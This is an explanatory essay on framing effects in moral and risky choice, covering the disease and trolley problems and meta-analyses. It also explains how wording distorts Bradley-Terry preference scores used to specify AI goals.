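# Framing effects on moral judgement, and how the category a choice is put in changes the values people report

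## What framing effects are, and what it means to specify values by human judgement

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in how a choice is worded, labelled or presented, while the facts stay the same. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1980s, in choices about money and medicine and in moral judgements. In the best-known case, most people favour a health programme when told it will save 200 of 600 threatened lives, but most of those told instead that 400 of the 600 will die reject the same programme.

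Philosophers took an interest in framing effects because they wanted to know how far to trust moral intuition. The effects now also matter in practice, because developers of artificial intelligence collect moral judgements and use them to decide what a system should aim at. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between two courses of action, fit a statistical model to the choices, and use that model to constrain the system's goals. The judgements, or the model fitted to them, then serve as a specification of what the system should pursue. Such a specification is always built from stated values, meaning the moral judgements, ratings, prices or choices that people report in answer to a question, and every question has to be worded in some way.

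### Frames and description invariance

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) introduced the term "decision frame" for the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. They wrote that this conception depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms and habits. An experimenter can't control the conception directly, but can control the wording, label or setting in which the person meets the choice. It is simplest to use "frame" for the wording, label or setting, and to treat the person's conception as one of the things an experiment tries to find out.

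A shift between frames is a mistake only if a preference should stay the same under every correct description of the same options. This requirement is called description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman compared breaking it to a walker changing her mind about which of two neighbouring mountains is taller as she moves along the valley. Something has gone wrong with her perception, since the mountains have not moved.

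Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rests on several assumptions, and theorists have given up some of them when faced with counterexamples. But everyone accepted invariance, according to Tversky and Kahneman (1986) in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. They thought it so basic that theorists rarely state it as an axiom and instead assume it in how they describe the options. For example, someone who writes "let A be the first option" has already assumed that A is the same option however it is described.

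Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, offered a test for whether two descriptions present the same options. If people recognise two versions as equivalent when they see them together, the versions should produce the same preference when people see them apart. The person choosing, rather than the experimenter, decides on reflection whether the versions are equivalent. This seems right, though it means that others can dispute an experimenter's claim that two versions are equivalent.

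The 1986 paper illustrates a violation with an experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The other respondents read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 people die during or just after surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame, and the shift was as large among experienced physicians as among clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman explain that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems larger to people than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

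### Changing the valence and changing the category

The lung cancer experiment is an example of valence framing, in which the experimenter describes the same outcomes in either positive or negative terms. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", although the two labels are equivalent. The difference shrank once people had tasted the meat, which suggests that wording matters most when people have little other information. People answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical moral dilemma have no comparable experience to draw on.

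Other changes of frame keep the outcomes the same but change what kind of issue the choice seems to be. Category assignment means treating a choice as an instance of one kind of issue rather than another, such as free speech rather than public order. Suppose an airline adds a few dollars to a fare and spends the money on reducing carbon dioxide emissions. It could call the charge a carbon tax or a carbon offset, and the passenger would pay the same amount for the same purpose. But calling it a tax groups it with things governments make people pay, and a passenger will apply her views about those to the charge, while calling it an offset groups it with things people do to clean up after themselves.

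It is harder to say that a passenger who accepts the offset and rejects the tax has made a mistake. Taxes are usually compulsory, so she may have inferred from the label that the charge was too, even though the airline never said so. In that case she was not judging the same option twice. A clearer description could remove that ambiguity, but she may still believe on reflection that a tax needs a kind of justification that a voluntary contribution doesn't. Her two answers would then follow from a principle she holds, and the open question would be which category the charge belongs to.

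Some critics raise a similar objection to valence framing. They argue that "90 live" and "10 die" convey different information in ordinary conversation, even though each implies the other. This objection has to be justified case by case, and it seems weaker where simple arithmetic connects the two versions.

### How experimenters measure the shift

An experimenter can show different frames to different people and compare the groups (a between-subjects design), or show both frames to the same person (a within-subject design). Between-subjects designs are much more common. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled the published experiments on the topic. Of the 109 articles they found, 86 used between-subjects designs and 19 used within-subject ones. One advantage of between-subjects designs is that each participant sees only one version,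 so they can't adjust their answers to look consistent.

But comparing groups reveals little about individuals. If each respondent in the lung cancer study would have given one definite answer to each version, the 26-percentage-point rise in preference for radiation means that at least 26 people in 100 would have changed their answer. The share could be as high as 62 in 100 if everyone who chose radiation in the survival frame would have switched to surgery in the mortality frame. The group percentages are consistent with any share in this range, and only a within-subject design can determine which is correct.

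To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert each result to an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Suppose people rate an act from 1 to 7, the average is 4.8 in one frame and 4.0 in the other, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then d is 0.8 divided by 1.6, or 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the lower group, so the two groups still overlap a great deal.

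McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.50 for between-subjects experiments. Journals tend to publish striking results rather than weak ones, however, and when the team corrected for this statistically, the estimate fell to 0.22. The correction fills in small, weak studies that seem to be missing from the record, so 0.22 depends on assumptions about what is missing.

The within-subject experiments gave a d of 0.67, but McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing it with the between-subject figure to conclude that people shift more when they see both frames. The two kinds of d are calculated with different denominators. A within-subject d divides the average change by the spread of the individual changes, which is narrow when people who give high ratings in one frame also do so in the other. In the example above, if people's ratings in the two frames correlated at 0.8, the same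 average change of 0.8 points would produce a d of about 0.79 instead of 0.5.

### From choices to scores

A percentage who prefer surgery is not yet something an agent can act on, since the agent will meet options that nobody has compared. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and remains the predominant approach, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The model gives each option a single number, its score u, and ties the scores to the choices by the rule

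$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = u(A) - u(B)$$

where P(A) is the probability that a person picks A from the pair and P(B) the probability that the person picks B. If 73% choose A and 27% choose B, the ratio is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Its natural logarithm is about 0.99, so A scores roughly 1 higher than B. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a difference of 2 corresponds to 88% choosing A.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every score would change none of them, so a score means nothing on its own. The model can also use the scores to predict choices between options that nobody has compared. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C. With many options and many choices, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Developers of language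 models use a similar method for written answers to a prompt. People pick the better of two answers, and a neural network learns to produce a score from the text.

A score of this kind measures how lopsided the choices were, but not why they were lopsided or how much anyone cared. The 73% might mean that 73 people in 100 would always choose A, or that all 100 waver and each choose A about three times in four. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, cautions that the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that preferences are never circular and that it doesn't matter who chose, and adds that real data often violate them.

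The rule treats the score as a property of the option, and this is the assumption that matters most for framing. It is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the notation, which includes u(A) and u(B) but not the words used to describe A and B. This is description invariance again, and again nobody has stated it as an axiom.

The lung cancer figures show what happens when it fails. In the survival frame, where 18% chose radiation, radiation scores 1.52 below surgery. In the mortality frame it scores only 0.24 below. The wording moves the difference by about 1.3, which is more than the gap between A and B in the earlier example. If researchers pool the answers and ignore the wording, the score depends on how many people happened to read each version. An equal mix puts radiation 0.80 below surgery, and a mix with nine survival questionnaires to every mortality questionnaire puts it 1.35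 below. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when choices don't follow the model, fitting it returns the closest approximation to the choices in the data, with pairs that people compared more often counting for more. With a single pair, researchers couldn't detect the problem from the fit, since some difference in scores will always match a single percentage exactly.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Surgery is ahead in both frames, so an agent that took the higher score would choose it either way. But if another consideration, such as cost, counted for 1 point in favour of radiation, the agent would choose surgery on the survival answers and radiation on the mortality answers. In the disease problem the majority reverses, so the agent's choice would change without any other consideration. A standard rough conversion to the Bradley-Terry scale multiplies d by 1.8.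 The average published effect of 0.50 then becomes about 0.9, enough to turn an even split into 71 to 29. The corrected figure of 0.22 becomes 0.4, which would turn it into 60 to 40.

A developer can avoid the pooling by letting the score depend on the wording as well as the option. Pukdee and colleagues already write the score as a function of the option and its context, which for a language model is the prompt. The score would then fit the judgements in each frame accurately, but the same treatment would have two scores, and the agent's choice would vary with the phrasing of the patient's chart.

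If the wording changes people's answers, which answer designers should give the agent depends on why they changed. The word "die" may have made people overreact to a one-in-ten risk, in which case the answers to the survival wording are the better guide. Or "90 live" may have led people to overlook a risk they do care about, in which case the answers to the mortality wording are better. An average of the two would be wrong in both cases, and designers can't work out from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

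## The disease problem: 200 people saved or 400 people dead

Tversky and Kahneman ran the best-known framing experiment as a short classroom questionnaire. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first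 programme.

The sure programme is the same in both versions, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble is also the same in both, with a one-third chance that everyone survives and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. On average it saves 200 people, as many as the sure programme, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either.

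Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the sure programme scores 0.94 above the gamble in the "saved" version and 1.27 below it in the "die" version. The change in wording shifts the score by 2.2, compared with 1.3 for the lung cancer figures.

### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their model of how people actually choose under risk. According to the theory, people see each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people are dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which all 600 are alive, so every death is a loss.

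People then attach a value to each gain or loss, and each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same holds for losses. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size. The 1981 paper gives only this general shape, but later work often uses the formula

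$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

The constants come from choices about money, so for lives they only illustrate the mechanism. Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| "Die" wording | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 |

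The sure programme has the higher value in the "saved" version, and the gamble has the higher value in the "die" version, which matches the experiment's results.

The reversal comes from the exponent. Saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is less bad than 400 certain deaths. The factor of 2.25, which represents people's greater sensitivity to losses, doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both options in the second row. Without it, the gamble would still score higher, at −186 against −195.

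The calculation leaves out another part of the theory, that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. If a two-thirds chance counted as 0.6, for instance, the gamble's value in the "die" version would rise from −418 to −376, strengthening the preference for it.

If prospect theory correctly explains why people reverse their choice, the reversal is hard to defend. The formula gives a saved life an average value of 0.53 when 200 people are saved and 0.46 when 600 are, and few people would accept that difference on reflection.

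Tversky and Kahneman also showed that the same attitudes to risk can leave people worse off by their own standards. They asked 150 respondents to make two choices. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most respondents (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together those choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one.

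### How large the effect is

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The original disease problem supplied 116 of the results in their comparison of scenarios, and another 91 came from versions that changed details such as the number of lives or the type of catastrophe. The average effect size (d) was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. The modified versions alone averaged 0.53, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular story. The original experiment found an unusually large effect, however, with a shift from 72% to 22%. That corresponds to a d of about 1.2, more than double the average for the same problem in published studies.

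Correcting for publication bias lowers the overall average effect from 0.50 to 0.22. The correction starts from a plot of each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should fall close to the true average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it, so the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel. In McDonald and colleagues' plot, small studies with weak effects were scarce. Many results also lay along the threshold for statistical significance, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then used trim-and-fill, a procedure that adds hypothetical studies to the thin side of the funnel until it is symmetrical and recalculates the average. It added 93 studies, and the new average of 0.22 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.28.

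The figure of 0.22 is probably too low for the disease problem itself. The procedure treats every gap in the funnel as a missing study, though small studies may differ from large ones for other reasons, and it gives a single estimate for all scenarios. A recent replication also points to a larger effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, analysed answers from 1,697 American adults who roughly matched the census on most characteristics, but not on education. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version, a d of about 0.6. Only 118 participants saw that wording, so the estimate is imprecise, but it is close to the uncorrected average.

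### Whether "200 saved" means exactly 200

Although the numbers in the original problem are equivalent, the descriptions are not equally complete. The description of the gamble covers all 600 people whichever way it turns out. The description of the sure programme includes only the 200 who are saved or only the 400 who die, so the reader has to infer what happens to the rest. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that filling in this missing information radically changes the effect.

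Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Suppose a reader expects "at least 200" saved to mean 250 in practice, and "at least 400" dead to mean 450. She would then expect the sure programme to save 250 people in the first version and 150 in the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. She would therefore be right to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

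In an experiment that Mandel published in 2014, participants chose between programmes for 600 people in a war-torn region and then reported how they had understood the number given for the sure programme. Of these participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who had read it as "at least" showed the framing effect. Other participants saw a complete description of the sure programme, under which 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. Only 24% of them read the number as "at least", and they showed no framing effect as a group.

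These results fit Mandel's explanation, but participants reported their interpretation after choosing, and some may have picked the interpretation that made their choice look sensible. Mandel tested the explanation more directly in another experiment by adding the word "exactly" to the problem. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people reading each version, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

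The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per version. In *Exactly* (2013), on their blog Data Colada, they report a strong framing effect even when the problem said "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly" in a yearly class demonstration. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the sure programme in one version and 25% in the other. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) add, in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles about money, where the same pattern of choices appears. Some people probably read "200" as a minimum, but the replications suggest that this reading explains at most part of the effect.

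Mandel's other finding, that the effect disappears when the descriptions are complete, held up better, though not entirely. DeKay tested 18 combinations of wording that described each option's good side, bad side or both. The table shows the percentage of choices for the gamble in four of the comparisons. Its wordings use the numbers from the original disease problem in place of those from DeKay's four scenarios.

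| Descriptions | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: "200 saved" or "400 die", with the gamble in full | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "400 not saved" or "200 do not die", with the gamble in full | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance none saved", or "400 die" against "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |

Completing the descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 points to about 10. Earlier studies generally found no gap with complete descriptions, but most had fewer than 100 people in this comparison, while DeKay had 477. An earlier experiment by DeKay and Dou also found that some of the effect remained. So more than half of the standard effect seems to depend on what the descriptions leave out, and the rest persists when each version states how many people live and how many die.

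The other rows show that the words "saved" and "die" matter less than which outcomes of each option the description mentions. Describing the sure programme by the number of people it will not save makes the gamble more attractive even in the "saved" version, which reverses the usual effect. In the last row, the share of choices for the gamble ranges from 11% to 82%, although every description is true of the same two options.

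DeKay explains most of this with a score. A description that mentions only the good side of an option gets +1, one that mentions only the bad side gets −1, and one that mentions both gets 0. People favour the option with the higher score. In the standard problem, the sure programme gets +1 when it is described as 200 people saved and −1 when it is described as 400 people dead, while the gamble always gets 0.

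This score predicts no framing effect when both descriptions are complete. To explain the 10 points that remain, DeKay supposes that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and estimates the first phrase's score at −0.23 instead of −1. The sure programme, described completely, then averages +0.39 in the "saved" version and, by the same reasoning, −0.39 in the "die" version. Of the eight models DeKay compared, only this one fully explained the framing effect. DeKay added it after registering the study's predictions and estimated the −0.23 from the same data, but it also fitted the earlier experiment well. If the model is right, the remaining effect is a response to how strong the words sound, which is no reason to prefer one programme to the other.

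### What a speaker's choice of words conveys

Even complete descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie developed this argument in 2006, and McKenzie and colleagues restate it. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's history.

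A choice of words can also reveal what the speaker thinks. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants playing supervisors gave a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe the record of either an impressive or an unimpressive team to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team, and can reasonably give it more money.

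This defence seems good for many framing effects in which people rate a single thing, such as a medical treatment or a pack of ground beef. It is much weaker for the disease problem, where the same wording applies to both programmes. Someone who talks about lives saved may be optimistic about the response to the disease, but that gives the listener no reason to prefer a sure programme to a gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has shown that the wording conveys a reason to favour either option.

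Even where the defence works and respondents reasonably take the wording as a hint, their answers partly reflect what they think the questioner believes. A specification of people's values built from those answers would include the questioner's apparent opinions along with the respondents' own.

### Fairness and the difference between harming and failing to save

The objections so far concern how people interpret the descriptions. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that respondents may also have moral reasons for their choices that a count of lives leaves out.

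One such reason is fairness. All 600 people share the same fate under the gamble, whereas some live and others die under the sure programme, even if each person had an equal chance at the start. Żuradzki and colleagues showed 164 participants all four descriptions together and asked them to rate how fair each programme was to the 600 people. Participants rated the "saved" version of the gamble as fairer than either version of the sure programme.

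Fairness is a legitimate reason to choose the gamble, but it applies equally in both versions, so it can't explain why people switch. Participants also rated the same gamble as fairer in the "saved" version than in the "die" version, even though they had just seen both descriptions.

Żuradzki's other suggestion could explain a switch. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. If the 600 are as good as dead, the sure programme rescues 200 of them, and gambling with lives that one could certainly save may seem wrong. If the 600 are alive, choosing the sure programme may feel like killing 400 people, and leaving their fate to chance may seem better. The word "die" might even suggest that the programme itself is lethal, like a dangerous vaccine.

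Żuradzki and colleagues found no significant differences between the programmes when they asked respondents whether each would harm or kill many people. If respondents thought the sure programme harmed people in the "die" version, they should have said that it harms or kills more people. In another study, between 20% and 30% of participants said they had chosen a programme because it seemed less harmful, and the share was similar whichever programme they had chosen. The problem also says that the disease kills people, so anyone who blames the programme has misread it. The distinction between harming and allowing harm may be morally important, but there is little evidence that it produces the reversal.

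### Whether the choice has a right answer

McKenzie and colleagues also argue that, even if the two versions mean exactly the same thing, a reversal proves that someone has made a mistake only if one programme is better by that person's own values. Both programmes in the disease problem have the same expected number of survivors. Someone who cares only about that number is indifferent between them, and loses nothing by choosing one programme in one version and the other in the next.

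Someone who is exactly indifferent between the two programmes would choose the sure one under either wording if it saved 201 people instead of 200. But many people may have no settled view on how to weigh the certainty of saving some against a chance of saving everyone. They might still be unsure at 201, or at 220, and the wording might determine which programme they choose without making either choice a mistake.

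Many people may well have no settled preference about the disease problem, but following the wording can still do harm. In the paired choices about money, most people chose a combination that was $10 worse in every outcome, and nobody wanted it once they saw the combined options. A lack of settled preferences is also a problem for anyone building a specification, because a score fitted to people's answers would record a preference they don't have.

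Kahneman and Tversky's criterion was whether people, on reflection, regard the two versions as equivalent. In 1984 they wrote that respondents who saw their conflicting answers wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. Frisch later asked people who had changed their answer between the two versions of the disease problem whether both called for the same answer. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

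McKenzie and colleagues recently gave participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem in turn. In the "saved" version, 71% chose the sure programme, compared with 55% in the "die" version, and about 20% of participants individually showed the framing effect. Most people therefore gave the same answer twice, though some may have done so to appear consistent. The researchers then showed the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall and 1.3 among those who had switched. Arguments for and against description invariance made almost no difference to the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

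People tend to defend answers they have just given, and 1.3 out of 3 is a weak defence. But if it is up to the person choosing whether two versions are equivalent, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed, some of those who switch haven't violated invariance by their own standards. Asking them which answer they stand by may not help a designer, since some would stand by both.

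## Trolley dilemmas worded as saving or killing, and the reliability of moral judgement

Someone who switches programmes in the disease problem can fairly say that neither was clearly better. That defence is harder to use for judgements of right and wrong, since the same act can hardly be wrong under one wording and permissible under another. Researchers have often studied such judgements with trolley dilemmas, which go back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Either act saves five people and kills one, yet many people accept diverting the trolley and most reject pushing the man.

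Philosophers use verdicts like these as evidence for moral principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. Killing the man in Push is the means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect of diverting the trolley. Verdicts are weaker evidence for any principle if they depend on the wording of the question or on which case people read first.

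### Saving the five or killing the one

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants dilemmas in which one set of people or another would die. Half read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, writes that in their Switch dilemma, people agreed more often with diverting the trolley when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one.

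Unlike "200 saved" and "400 die", these two wordings are not equivalent, because saving the five and killing the one are different consequences of a single act, and neither implies the other. Participants have the same facts under both wordings only because the story gives all of them both consequences. The wording therefore adds no fact about who lives and who dies, but it can change which consequence people have in mind when they answer.

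The wording might also hint at what the agent intends. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment with a similar dilemma. Carl, standing on a pier, can draw a shark away from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is swimming in between. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement that Carl should make the noises. One version of the statement added that the five swimmers would be saved, and the other that the fisherman would be killed. This difference significantly changed the ratings of people with no training in philosophy.

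A reader of their article suggested that people might take "saved" as a sign that Carl means to save and "killed" as a sign that he means to kill. Acts done in order to kill are usually wrong, so people would at least be responding to something that matters morally. Horvath and Wiegmann answered that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants the fisherman dead, so anyone who infers this has misread the case. This seems right about the shark case, and it also suggests a kinder description of the error, as a habit that works well in ordinary conversation but fails in a story that has already stated all the facts.

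In a second experiment, Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the order of the dilemmas instead of the wording. Order changed the answers in a series with only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

Philosophers who write about framing usually count order as part of the frame, though psychologists often reserve the term for wording. Order effects are easier to defend than wording effects, because people can learn something from the earlier case. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may notice for the first time that diverting the trolley also kills somebody, and so judge Switch more harshly. This explanation is much less plausible for people who have known both cases for years, so professional philosophers are a good group to test.

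### Whether philosophers do better

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups saw pairs of moral scenarios. The order affected all three groups' judgements to a similar degree. Across all participants, 70% gave the two kinds of trolley case the same rating when cases like Push came first, compared with 54% when cases like Switch came first.

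Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, explains why the order matters. People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then condemn Switch too. People who see Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push, so they rate the two cases differently.

The researchers then asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect by answering "worse", compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. A second pair of scenarios concerned moral luck, where two people behave identically but only one happens to cause harm. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to rate the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 28% when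 both orders encouraged equal ratings. For philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel takes this as a sign that many philosophers choose a principle afterwards to fit verdicts they reached for other reasons. A commenter objected that some philosophers think ethics should work this way, by finding the principle behind our verdicts on particular cases. Schwitzgebel replied that someone could reach a true principle this way, but that a consistent principle can't explain the verdicts if the chosen principle changes with the order of the questions. If he is right, asking experts for principles instead of verdicts would not protect a specification from framing effects.

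A larger study supported the finding about verdicts better than the one about principles. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate Switch and one other case. For half of them the other case was Push, and for the rest it was Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever that drops a person into the path of the runaway vehicle. The table shows the average ratings of both groups together, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

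| Case | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The neutral point on this scale is 4, so the average verdict on Switch moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Of the participants who saw Switch first, 24% rated it the same as Push, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. In one analysis the effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was larger among philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% of whom rated the pair equally in one order and 56% in the other, but there were only 99 of them and this difference was not significant either.

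The study also included the disease problem and a matching story about a nuclear accident. In the first story they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. The effect was no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects or loss aversion.

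Participants who were asked to reflect showed the same effects of order and wording as the other participants. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other half, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one instead of 49.

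If the wording had conveyed a minimum, as Mandel's "at least" explanation holds, it should have done so equally in both stories. But answers to the second story moved towards those that people gave to the opposite wording, as if participants were trying to stay consistent with their first choice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate the earlier effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw the other case first. This failure to replicate is not decisive, because the questionnaire differed from the earlier one in several ways and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original. Philosophers' views of another principle did shift. In the group that had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming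 someone less directly, compared with 22% in the group that had read Push. Verdicts on cases seem to depend on order even among experts, and order also seems to affect endorsement of some principles, though in ways that are hard to predict.

Horvath and Wiegmann later tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. Overall, framing changed both groups' judgements. The change was smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. A version of the disease problem produced the largest effect and influenced both groups. The shark dilemma influenced laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers, which may mean that philosophers have learned to ignore the difference between "saved" and "killed" in cases that resemble the trolley problem. However, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects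 at once.

### From framing effects to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, used results like these against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without any support from other beliefs. An intuitionist might say, for example, that we can know that torturing a child is wrong without deriving it from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, which he published in 2008, has four premises:

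1. If people form moral judgements in circumstances where those judgements are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the judgements are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Where moral judgements are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral judgements are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they are.

He concludes that moral judgements in those circumstances need independent support.

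Framing effects can show that moral judgements are unreliable even without an agreed list of moral truths to check them against. Suppose someone says that diverting the trolley is wrong after reading about killing the one, but would have called it permissible after reading about saving the five. Calling it wrong commits her to its being wrong however the question is worded, so the two answers can't both be correct. She would be mistaken under one of the wordings, even if nobody can tell which.

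Demaree-Cotton accepts this reasoning but denies that it is enough to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. Eyesight is sometimes wrong too, and hardly anyone concludes that we never know what we see. Whether a judgement is justified depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong declined to name a precise limit, but he held that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to put the chance of error as high as 0.45. He also wrote that framing effects make the chance of error large, but according to Demaree-Cotton, he assumed this without calculating it.

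She proposed calculating this from the difference between frames. If 90% of people call an act right in one frame and 20% do in another, the difference is 70 percentage points, so she infers that a person picked at random has a 70% chance of having an answer that depends on the frame and a 30% chance of giving the same answer either way. She applied this method to published experiments on moral judgement, most of them about order, and found that between 60% and 96% of people would have given the same answer in both frames, with an average of 80%. Including the comparisons she left out, which showed no significant framing effect, would have raised the average. She concluded that 80% is probably good enough for a judgement to count as justified until someone produces a reason against it.

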